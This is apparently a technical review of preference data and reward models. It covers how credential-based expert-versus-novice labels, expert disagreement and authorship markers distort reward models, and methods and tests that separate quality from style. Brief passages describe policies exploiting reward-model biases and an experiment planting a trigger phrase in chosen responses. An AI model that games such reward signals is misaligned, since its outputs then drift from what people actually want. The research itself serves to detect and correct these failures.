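Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured both numbers in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of language models on professional work. They recruited experts in 44 occupations, from nurses to estate agents, with an average of 14 years of experience. Each expert supplied tasks from their own job and the finished work, such as a report or a slide deck. Seven language models attempted 220 of these tasks, and other experts in the same occupation compared the unlabelled results, spending more than an hour on each comparison.

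The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Always preferring the expert's version would have been right in the other 52.4%, which is little better than chance.

Two graders of the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Ignoring ties, graders would agree about this often if they split 82–18 on every comparison. But the figure is an average over all seven models, and graders agreed most about the weaker ones. For the best model, some of the rule's labels would be overconfident and others backwards, and the average doesn't show how many of each.

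Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was in cases where it had lost to the expert's. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's version was better. In another 29%, the new expert called it bad or catastrophic, and in the rest, nearly half, acceptable but weaker than the expert's. A credential label does not distinguish a dangerous answer from a slightly thin one.

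The rule then became much less accurate because the models improved. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported that the new model won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, so the expert's version was strictly better in only about 15%. If a dataset builder had kept the rule and updated the model, the labels would have gone from being right half the time to being wrong or unsupported about 85% of the time, in about half a year.

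### Physicians and missing facts

In medicine, the largest set of repeated judgements comes from HealthBench, a test of language models' answers to health questions. Physicians decide whether an answer meets a stated criterion, such as one about emergency referrals or asking for missing context. The data therefore measure how far qualified readers agree about one text, not which of two texts they prefer.

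Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Nearly every case had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Two people saying yes at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians were only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

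Very little of the variation in the physicians' yes-or-no judgements came from some physicians being stricter than others. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of it, the criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was particular to the case.

Physicians disagreed more often when a question lacked information. A separate panel of physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Where a question was ambiguous or left out facts that the patient could have supplied, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases. They disagreed on 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical, because the science isn't settled, and on 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Doctors apparently agree fairly well on how to answer a question that medicine can't resolve, but disagree more when they have to guess at facts about the patient.

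Even so, these tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas tested medical specialty, the wording of the criteria, answer length and the meaning of the text, but none predicted well which cases the physicians would disagree on.

### Psychiatrists with different standards

Three certified psychiatrists agreed much less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and other problems. The psychiatrists practised with the scoring guide together for 90 minutes, then each scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model had written it.

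The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values under 0.40 count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts and least about replies on attention disorders, although the difference between these extremes was only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

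The lowest figure was for how well a reply made clear the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. In an interview, C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2.

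Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts hold different clinical philosophies, and that their average score represents nobody's judgement. They doubt that more practice together would help, because it might make the experts conform rather than judge better. The interviews make their conclusion convincing for the limits of AI.

The ICC figures probably overstate how much the three would disagree about preference pairs, because this version of the ICC counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If C scored every reply one point below A, both would still pick the same reply from any pair. Strictness clearly played a part, since A's score was higher than C's in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. The scores on the limits of AI have a different problem, since a rater who gives 92% of replies the same score provides almost no preferences to learn from.

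The paper takes C's high scores on the two harm scales as a sign that C saw more danger in the replies, but it describes 5 as the best score on every scale. If that applies to the harm scales, C saw the least danger of the three.

### When experts do agree

Clinicians can agree much more closely on the same subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a scoring guide for how chatbots treat users who may be at risk of suicide. Three of the study's six clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three gave the same rating 74.7% of the time, and two of the three agreed in nearly all the other cases.

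The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, using a concrete guide. For example, they judged whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when it needed to. In an earlier round, described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians had only limited training with the guide, and their ratings matched between 36% and 48% of the time, depending on the question. Other things changed between the two rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to training alone. The six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and got feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations.

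High agreement of this kind shows that the clinicians apply the guide in the same way, but not that they would have written the same guide or would prefer the reply it favours. Preferences and scores can differ, as when the tutoring annotators chose "Great try! What was your first step?" over a reply with a perfect criteria score.

Averaging is another way to get a stable result from experts who disagree. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had 8 to 10 experts score each transcript of an AI counsellor talking to a simulated client in Japanese. On four of the five scales, a single expert's scores had an ICC of 0.20 to 0.26, no better than the psychiatrists'. The averaged scores had an ICC of 0.79 to 0.84, though those figures seem to be calculated for a bigger panel than rated any one transcript. For 8 to 10 raters, the usual formula still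 gives about 0.67 to 0.78. On the fifth scale, the ICC was 0.03 for a single expert and only 0.30 for the average.

There is also evidence that experts agree about creative writing, which many people would expect to be the most subjective case. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of story comparisons, cites a 1982 paper by the psychologist Teresa Amabile for the finding that expert readers agree closely when they rank poetry and prose. The MFA-trained readers who judged imitations of famous authors also agreed reasonably well, unlike the general public. A panel's ranking can be stable even if its members' individual rankings aren't, so a finding of high agreement is most useful when it specifies which kind of ranking it describes.

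### Error, standards and texts of equal worth

When seven experts out of ten prefer one text, the other three may have made a mistake, applied a different standard, or picked at random between equally good texts. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same score gap in each case, but how a developer should handle the disagreement depends on its cause.

Experts' errors show up when they judge the same case twice and reach different conclusions. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies a second time. For atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

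Business judgements can also shift. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored machine-generated business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. If disagreement comes from errors like these, then as more judgements are collected, the majority converges on what the experts would say without the errors, and the ideal score gap is larger than the one calculated from the raw votes.

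Collecting more judgements doesn't resolve a difference in standards. If A and C disagree about what an AI system must disclose, the majority depends on how many panelists share each view. A developer has to choose a standard, or keep the labels separate and record who gave each one.

Asking experts to write down their standards may not be enough either. Lin and colleagues edited a language model to predict each expert's scores, at first using only the expert's professional background. When they added the expert's stated criteria, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for one. Lin and colleagues suspect that these criteria, which they collected after the scoring, don't fully describe how the experts had decided. The editing method may instead have handled the longer text badly.

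Experts can seem to have different standards when the prompt is only missing facts. One of the psychiatrists said of rating a reply, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two experts with the same standard will disagree if one pictures a lonely teenager and the other an adult with a therapist. Adding facts about the person to the prompt should remove that disagreement, and the HealthBench results suggest this is worth trying.

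If the two texts are equally good, the right label is a tie. GPT-5's "acceptable but weaker" work was presumably often nearly as good as the expert's. Such pairs are hard to spot with a small panel, because ten judges with no preference would still split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

### What a 70–30 split is worth

A 70–30 split gives an ideal score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, as before. The same formula covers other splits:

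| Experts who prefer the expert's text | Ideal score gap | How often two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 52% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 58% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% |
| 100% | No finite value | 100% |

Credential labels put every pair in the last row.

Suppose a reward model trained on credential labels scores the expert's text five points higher, predicting that 99.3% of experts prefer it. If 70% do, the model's average loss on their judgements is 1.51. The loss would be 0.61 with the ideal gap and 0.69 if the model scored the two texts equally. Any gap above about 1.8 gives a higher loss than equal scores, even though the model ranks the texts correctly.

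This affects reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards, but not best-of-n sampling, which uses only their order. In reinforcement learning, a change that adds five points of reward by making a text more typical of an expert outweighs five separate improvements, each of which 70% of experts would prefer.

If a developer knows that experts prefer the expert's text 70% of the time overall, they can train towards 0.7 instead of 1, much as *TAD* softens its labels to 0.9. But the target is then 0.7 for every pair, even those where nearly everyone prefers the novice's text.

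### Errors that more data cannot remove

Experts' occasional mistakes cancel out, like the wrong labels in the example of two models with different accuracies. Credential labels do lasting damage where experts have a habit that makes their texts worse. Suppose 60% of doctors' answers contain unexplained jargon, compared with 20% of students' answers, and 70% of readers prefer the plain version of an otherwise identical answer. If the doctor's answer is always labelled better, 86% of the pairs in which only one answer has jargon will favour jargon. The reward for jargon that best fits these labels is 1.79, whereas the one that matches readers' preferences is −0.85.

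The estimate of 86% has a margin of error of about three points with 1,000 credential-labelled pairs and about 0.3 points with 100,000. The additional data only reduces the uncertainty in the reward model's learned preference for jargon.

Suppose instead that readers compare the answers blind, and a clerk then swaps 30% of the labels at random. Jargon now wins 42% of the time instead of 30%, and its reward is −0.32 instead of −0.85. The reward is too small in magnitude but still negative, and more data makes the sign clearer. A reward model can learn the correct order from labels with this many random errors, while a credential rule with fewer errors overall can teach it the wrong order if those errors all favor the same trait.

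Labelling by credentials gives the wrong answer on exactly the pairs where the expert wrote the worse text. Repeating the labelling doesn't help either, because the rule gives the same labels every time, whereas a second reader may catch the first one's mistake.

### When the judge can see the author

A judge who knows who wrote a text may reproduce much of the credential label while appearing to judge the text. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by two members of their own team, Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, who was little known. Reviewers saw the same manuscript with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name, or no name.

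| Author shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

The two versions differed by only one line, but the researchers report in a summary for the Peer Review Congress that Smith's version received more than ten times as many recommendations to accept as the anonymous one.

The percentages in the table match those for the 313 reviewers who agreed to review before they saw any name and were randomly assigned a version of the paper. This design rules out the possibility that a famous economist's name attracted keener reviewers, who might also be kinder. More people did accept the invitation when it named Smith (38.5%) than when it named Inoua (28.5%), according to *Pandora's Box*, a later account of the experiment.

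On the log-odds scale that reward models use, replacing Inoua's name with Smith's changes the odds of rejection by 1.83, more than twice the gap for a 70–30 preference. The comparison is rough, because recommending rejection isn't the same as choosing between two texts. The experiment also used only one paper in one field, so the effect might be smaller for a short reply to a pupil, which a judge can check in seconds.

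An author's reputation is a poor basis for a training label, because the reward model never sees the author's name. If judges favour well-known authors, the model can fit their labels only by rewarding features of the text that those authors tend to share. This is a problem even when the judges' trust is reasonable, as it may be when a reviewer can't verify every step and takes the author's record as evidence that the steps are right.

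Observational evidence also supports this. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 leading computer science conferences, some of which show reviewers the authors' names. At these conferences, newcomers to the conference had a smaller share of the papers, after adjusting for its size, age and reputation. Conferences that hide names may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

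Removing the name doesn't always hide the author. Patwardhan and colleagues took the models' names out of the file names in GDPval, but they warn that graders may still have recognised the source. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who thinks that professionals do better work than machines could then mark down a text because its dashes suggest a machine wrote it, and the label would still count as a blind judgement.

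## Building and testing pairs that separate quality from authorship

An author's habits remain in the text even when the name is hidden. To get labels that follow quality, a dataset builder has to change the texts, the pairing or the source of the label. Each option has drawbacks, and most still leave some trace of the author.

### Minimal revisions

One approach is to make the two texts in a pair nearly identical. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CLAIR. The model to be improved, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt, and a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, lightly edits the answer to make it clearer, more accurate and more engaging. The edited version becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. The label is still based on credentials, but the texts differ in far fewer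 ways.

For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo also answered the same 32,000 prompts from scratch, and its answers beat Llama's by rule. In a third dataset, GPT-4 Turbo judged pairs of Llama's own answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each dataset with DPO and with APO-zero, their own objective. DPO only widens the gap between the two responses, while APO-zero explicitly makes the chosen one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The table shows how Llama's score changed on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, in percentage points averaged over 18 points in training:

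| Chosen response | Rejected response | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's edit of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | −6.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama's better answer | Llama's worse answer | +0.6 | 0.0 |

The same strong model supplied the chosen text in the first two rows, and editing beat writing from scratch by more than five points under both objectives. But under DPO, even the edited pairs lowered the score on average, and judged pairs from a single author did better. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points comes from the best of the 18 checkpoints, so it is somewhat optimistic.

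The pairs still don't control for the editor's style, because GPT-4 Turbo edited every chosen response and no rejected one. In one example, Llama miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table. The edit corrects the number but also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A reward model trained on this pair could learn to give higher scores for correct counting or for flourishes.

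A builder can weaken this marker by having the editor make some texts worse. Petukhova and Kochmar had Claude Sonnet 4 improve weak tutoring replies and worsen good ones, usually one aspect at a time. Of their 11,346 synthetic pairs, Claude's edit is preferred to an original reply in 4,186, and the original is preferred in 2,890. Claude edited both replies in another 3,416, and the remaining 854 are mixed. Always choosing Claude's edit over an original would therefore be right only 59% of the time, but it would be right on every CLAIR pair.

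When Petukhova and Kochmar added 833 pairs in which Claude had made the pupil's mistake clearer, their smallest reward model improved from 0.68 to 0.74 on human-judged pairs, while two larger ones improved only from 0.69 to 0.70. Claude's edit was the preferred reply in all 833 pairs, so this mixture lacked the balance of the full set. But the test replies contained no such edits, so learning to recognise them could hardly have raised the scores.

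### One author, or matched texts

A builder can also take both responses from one author, by sampling two answers from one model or asking one teacher for two replies, and have someone choose between them blind. Each pair then needs a second response and a judgement, which is expensive when human experts do the writing.

*More is Less* (2025) illustrates the risk of mixing authors when training a model to refuse harmful requests. The chosen responses came from an existing dataset and the rejected ones from language models. The researchers suspected that length revealed the source, so they made the average lengths similar. They also tried keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores, but neither change solved the problem. Matching removes only the differences someone thought to measure, and it discards data.

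*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) cites a case where naively mixing several models' responses raised the attack success rate from 12% to 51%. Its own method pairs responses by whether they meet a stated criterion, regardless of which model wrote them. A scorer rates each response on the criterion and on overall quality. If two responses differ a lot in overall quality but little on the criterion, the method drops the pair, because style may explain the difference. This helps only if style doesn't also affect the criterion scores.

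### Rewriting both texts into one style

A builder can have a language model rewrite the expert's and the novice's text in the same style instead of looking for texts that already match. The model has to rewrite both, because if it rewrites only one, traces of its own style will distinguish that text from the other.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use the same principle to measure what a reward model rewards. To test the effect of a feature, they have GPT-4o remove it from a text that has it, then put it back. They ignore the original and compare the scores of the two rewrites. For a text $y$ with the feature, the estimate is

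$$\delta = r\big(\text{feature removed, then restored}\big) - r\big(\text{feature removed}\big)$$

For instance, GPT-4o tends to correct typos even when not asked to. Both rewrites then have clean spelling, so the correction cancels out.

To test this, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel should not affect the reward, but comparing the originals with single rewrites wrongly suggested that it lowered the score, and the error grew with the number of typos. The double rewrite kept the estimate close to zero.

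The method is cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 reviews, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite. But it assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions, and that those changes affect the reward independently of the feature under test. Rewriting expert and novice texts could easily break the first assumption. A model asked to polish "try again" may add a hint, which would reduce the difference in quality as well as style.

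Turning novice text into expert text is probably harder than the reverse. *Expertise Style Transfer* (2020) tested both directions on earlier systems. Their output matched the target style 39.6% of the time when they made lay sentences sound expert and 42.5% of the time when they did the reverse. Current models write far better, but as the paper explains, making a sentence more expert still requires knowledge that the original may not contain.

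### Breaking the link between marker and label

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add new pairs without changing the texts. For each prompt, they borrow the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts, which gives four off-topic answers. They label both of the prompt's own responses, including the rejected one, as better than all four, and they label any two off-topic answers as a tie. This produces 14 extra pairs for each original pair, eight with a winner and six ties.

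Because the borrowed answers include winning responses to other prompts, a favourite opening phrase now appears in many losing responses. The phrase gets no credit in the ties. In the earlier example, a marker appeared in 80% of expert texts and 20% of novice texts. If the reward model has to give the marker the same credit wherever it appears, the extra pairs cut that credit from 2.77 to about 0.3.

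Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and added only those extra pairs that the first reward model got clearly wrong, bringing the total to 2.4 million. The method needs no new text or human labels, but it more than triples the training data. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, gaining 14 points on difficult chat questions but losing four on reasoning. When the new reward model picked the best of 64 answers, its picks averaged 1,770 characters, down from 2,992, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found this augmentation effective.

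Liu and colleagues also added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses. The ordinary reward model learned to favour answers with the phrase, and the augmented model was less affected.

With credential labels, this method can still leave a reward model favoring the marker of expert authorship. In every original pair, both responses are on topic and the expert's wins, so a flexible model can fit all the labels by rewarding the marker only when an answer is on topic. The borrowed answers can't correct this because they are all off topic.

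A variant in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating quality from authorship. A language model rewrites the rejected answer so that it has the chosen answer's content but keeps its own style, and the new pair is labeled a tie. For tutoring, that would mean putting the teacher's hint into the novice's words and teaching the reward model that the two replies are equally good. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the rewrite never matches the content exactly and also changes some of the style.

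Their method, Crome, also includes pairs in which a language model has improved or damaged one quality of a response, such as factual accuracy. The standard version uses off-topic ties like those in RRM. On RewardBench, it scored 85.5% to RRM's 83.5% with a Bradley–Terry reward model, and 87.8% to RRM's 82.5% with a model that compares two responses directly. The version with on-topic ties did best on a test that rewords responses without changing their meaning. These experiments all used ordinary preference data, so nobody yet knows how much the ties would help with expert–novice pairs.

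### Experts as judges and as authors of criteria

Experts can also contribute without writing either text, by judging pairs blind or by writing criteria. Judging takes their time on every pair, but they only need to write the criteria once, and a model can then apply them to any number of texts.

Judging replies and setting the criteria work well together. Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators first compared replies, then discussed their choices and agreed on an order of priorities: factual accuracy, then identifying the mistake, then guiding the pupil step by step. Written guidelines were not an adequate substitute for human judges, since language models given them matched the human choices in at most 66% of pairs, and combining three models reached only 67%.

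*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a method that learns criteria from expert writing by searching for ones that experts' texts meet and a model's texts don't. It then trains the model to meet them and repeats the search until it finds no clear gap. The method selects criteria by how well they separate the two sources, so they form a written test of authorship. Unlike with an ordinary discriminator, a person can read the criteria and delete any that describe only a habit. The paper reports large gains in three kinds of writing, but notes that the criteria may be biased towards its own model and don't fully capture expert quality.

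### When correcting one bias feeds another

Lamparth and colleagues show that when a reward model overvalues length, subtracting a length penalty from its reward can push the policy towards a different bias. They call this reward bias substitution.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 across the starting policy's answers, and their correlation is −0.5 because hedging takes up words. The reward model gives one point per unit of each. If both features follow a joint normal distribution, the best policy shifts their averages by

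$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\, g$$

where $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances and $g$ the reward for each feature. With $\beta = 1$, both averages rise by 0.5, because each reward raises its own feature by 1 and lowers the other by 0.5. Without the reward for length, confidence rises by the full 1. The reward for length had been holding confidence back, although nobody intended it to. If the correlation were +0.5 instead, removing the reward for length would lower confidence.

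Lamparth and colleagues found the same pattern in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, four times each. From no penalty to the strong one, these averages changed:

| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
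| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change reliably. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. How it did so is less certain. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and some of the lost accuracy may come from having less room to work out an answer.

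An ordinary test of the reward model would miss all this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test set the same, and show that changing only the starting policy can produce each of these outcomes. In the invented example, changing the sign of the correlation has the same effect.

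They also retested a published correction that estimates how scores depend on length and subtracts the estimate. Across five reward models, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-n compares, all four leading reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer answers. In one case, accuracy on school maths fell by 3.6 points.

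Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five had lowered true quality in at least one setting. Twelve had improved the policy's results, but the researchers who proposed them hadn't checked a full set of other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two different starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in their outputs.

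Expert texts contain many markers at once, so if a developer penalises one, a credential-trained reward model seems especially likely to encourage another. For example, penalising long tutoring replies might produce a tutor that asks more empty questions, but nobody has tested this.

### Crossing content with style

A test set can separate quality from authorship by combining each kind of content with each style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published example. For most of its 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct answer and a wrong one. Each answer has a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. The benchmark compares every correct version with every wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

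In one example, a reward model gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48 and a copy with one wrong word 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, one of the best reward models of the time was right in 46.6% of comparisons, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 70.1% over all comparisons. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses the benchmark.

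RM-Bench doesn't fully separate quality from authorship, because for 284 harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers. It also varies style only in length and formatting, which are much easier to change than the way a teacher talks to a child.

### A series of tests for a trained reward model

The easiest test is to try simple rules on the same pairs. One rule picks the longer text. Another uses a stylometric classifier, which identifies authors from features such as punctuation, sentence length and common words, without checking whether the content is right. If the classifier picks the expert 80% of the time, a reward model that does so 83% of the time is only a small improvement.

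Splitting the results by the classifier's prediction is even more informative. In the example of the marker and the correct answer, the ideal credential-trained reward model picks the expert in every pair where only the expert uses the marker, in 60% of pairs where both or neither use it, and in none where only the novice uses it. A perfect judge of correctness would pick the expert in 60% of pairs in each group.

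The next test uses pairs of texts by the same author. Blind judges compare two replies from one teacher, or two samples from one model, and the tester counts how often the reward model agrees with them. Recognising the author can't help the reward model choose between the two texts. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The tester also needs to know how often the judges agree with each other, because these pairs are often close in quality.

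Testing a reward model on experts and novices held out of training shows whether it has merely memorised particular authors. Each split requires an extra training run. A large drop in accuracy suggests that it has, but a small drop is only weak evidence that it learned quality, since experts as a group may share a style. In Bridge, the novices all used one company's templates, so a proper test would hold out the whole tutoring service.

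The most direct test is a two-by-two set, with expert or novice content in expert or novice style. The replies and scores below are invented. They return to the pupil who works out 15 − 6 and gets 11:

| Reply | Content | Style | Model that rewards content | Model that rewards style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If you start at 15 and count back six, where do you land?" | Expert | Expert | 2.0 | 2.0 |
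| "Good try! Count back six from 15 and check where you land." | Expert | Novice | 1.7 | −1.1 |
| "Let's think about this one together. What could you do differently this time?" | Novice | Expert | −1.1 | 1.7 |
| "Good try! Try again." | Novice | Novice | −1.4 | −1.4 |

An ordinary expert–novice test compares only the top and bottom rows. Both models score the expert 3.4 points higher there, which corresponds to a 97% chance of winning, so the test can't distinguish them. The models differ on the middle rows, where the first gives the higher score to the useful hint in a novice's words and the second gives it to the empty question that sounds like a teacher's.

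The effect of content is the gap between expert and novice content, averaged over the two styles. It is 3.1 points for the first model and 0.3 for the second. The effect of style, averaged over the two kinds of content, is 0.3 points for the first model and 3.1 for the second. Real reward models will presumably fall in between.

Style can legitimately affect a reply's score. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models answer each question in four styles, then wrote prompts that each made one of the four the best choice. For example, a request for a legal definition of armed robbery calls for a different answer from a request to explain it to teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Blind judges should therefore compare the same four replies used in the two-by-two test. If 60% of them prefer the expert style when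 the content is the same, that style should add 0.41 points, and a reward model that adds 3.1 greatly overvalues it.

The same rewriter should produce all four versions, and teachers then need to check that the rewriting preserved the content. At the price Reber and colleagues paid, four rewrites for each of 200 conversations would cost about a dollar. Judging all six pairs per conversation would take 40 hours at two minutes per pair. A single search of preprints found no two-by-two test on expert–novice pairs, but it could have missed one.

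A reward model that passes these tests still needs checking on the answers it selects. The tester can have it choose the best of 16 or 64 answers from at least two policies, and ask blinded judges whether its choices beat random ones. Comparing the markers in the chosen and random answers shows which habits a policy would learn in training.
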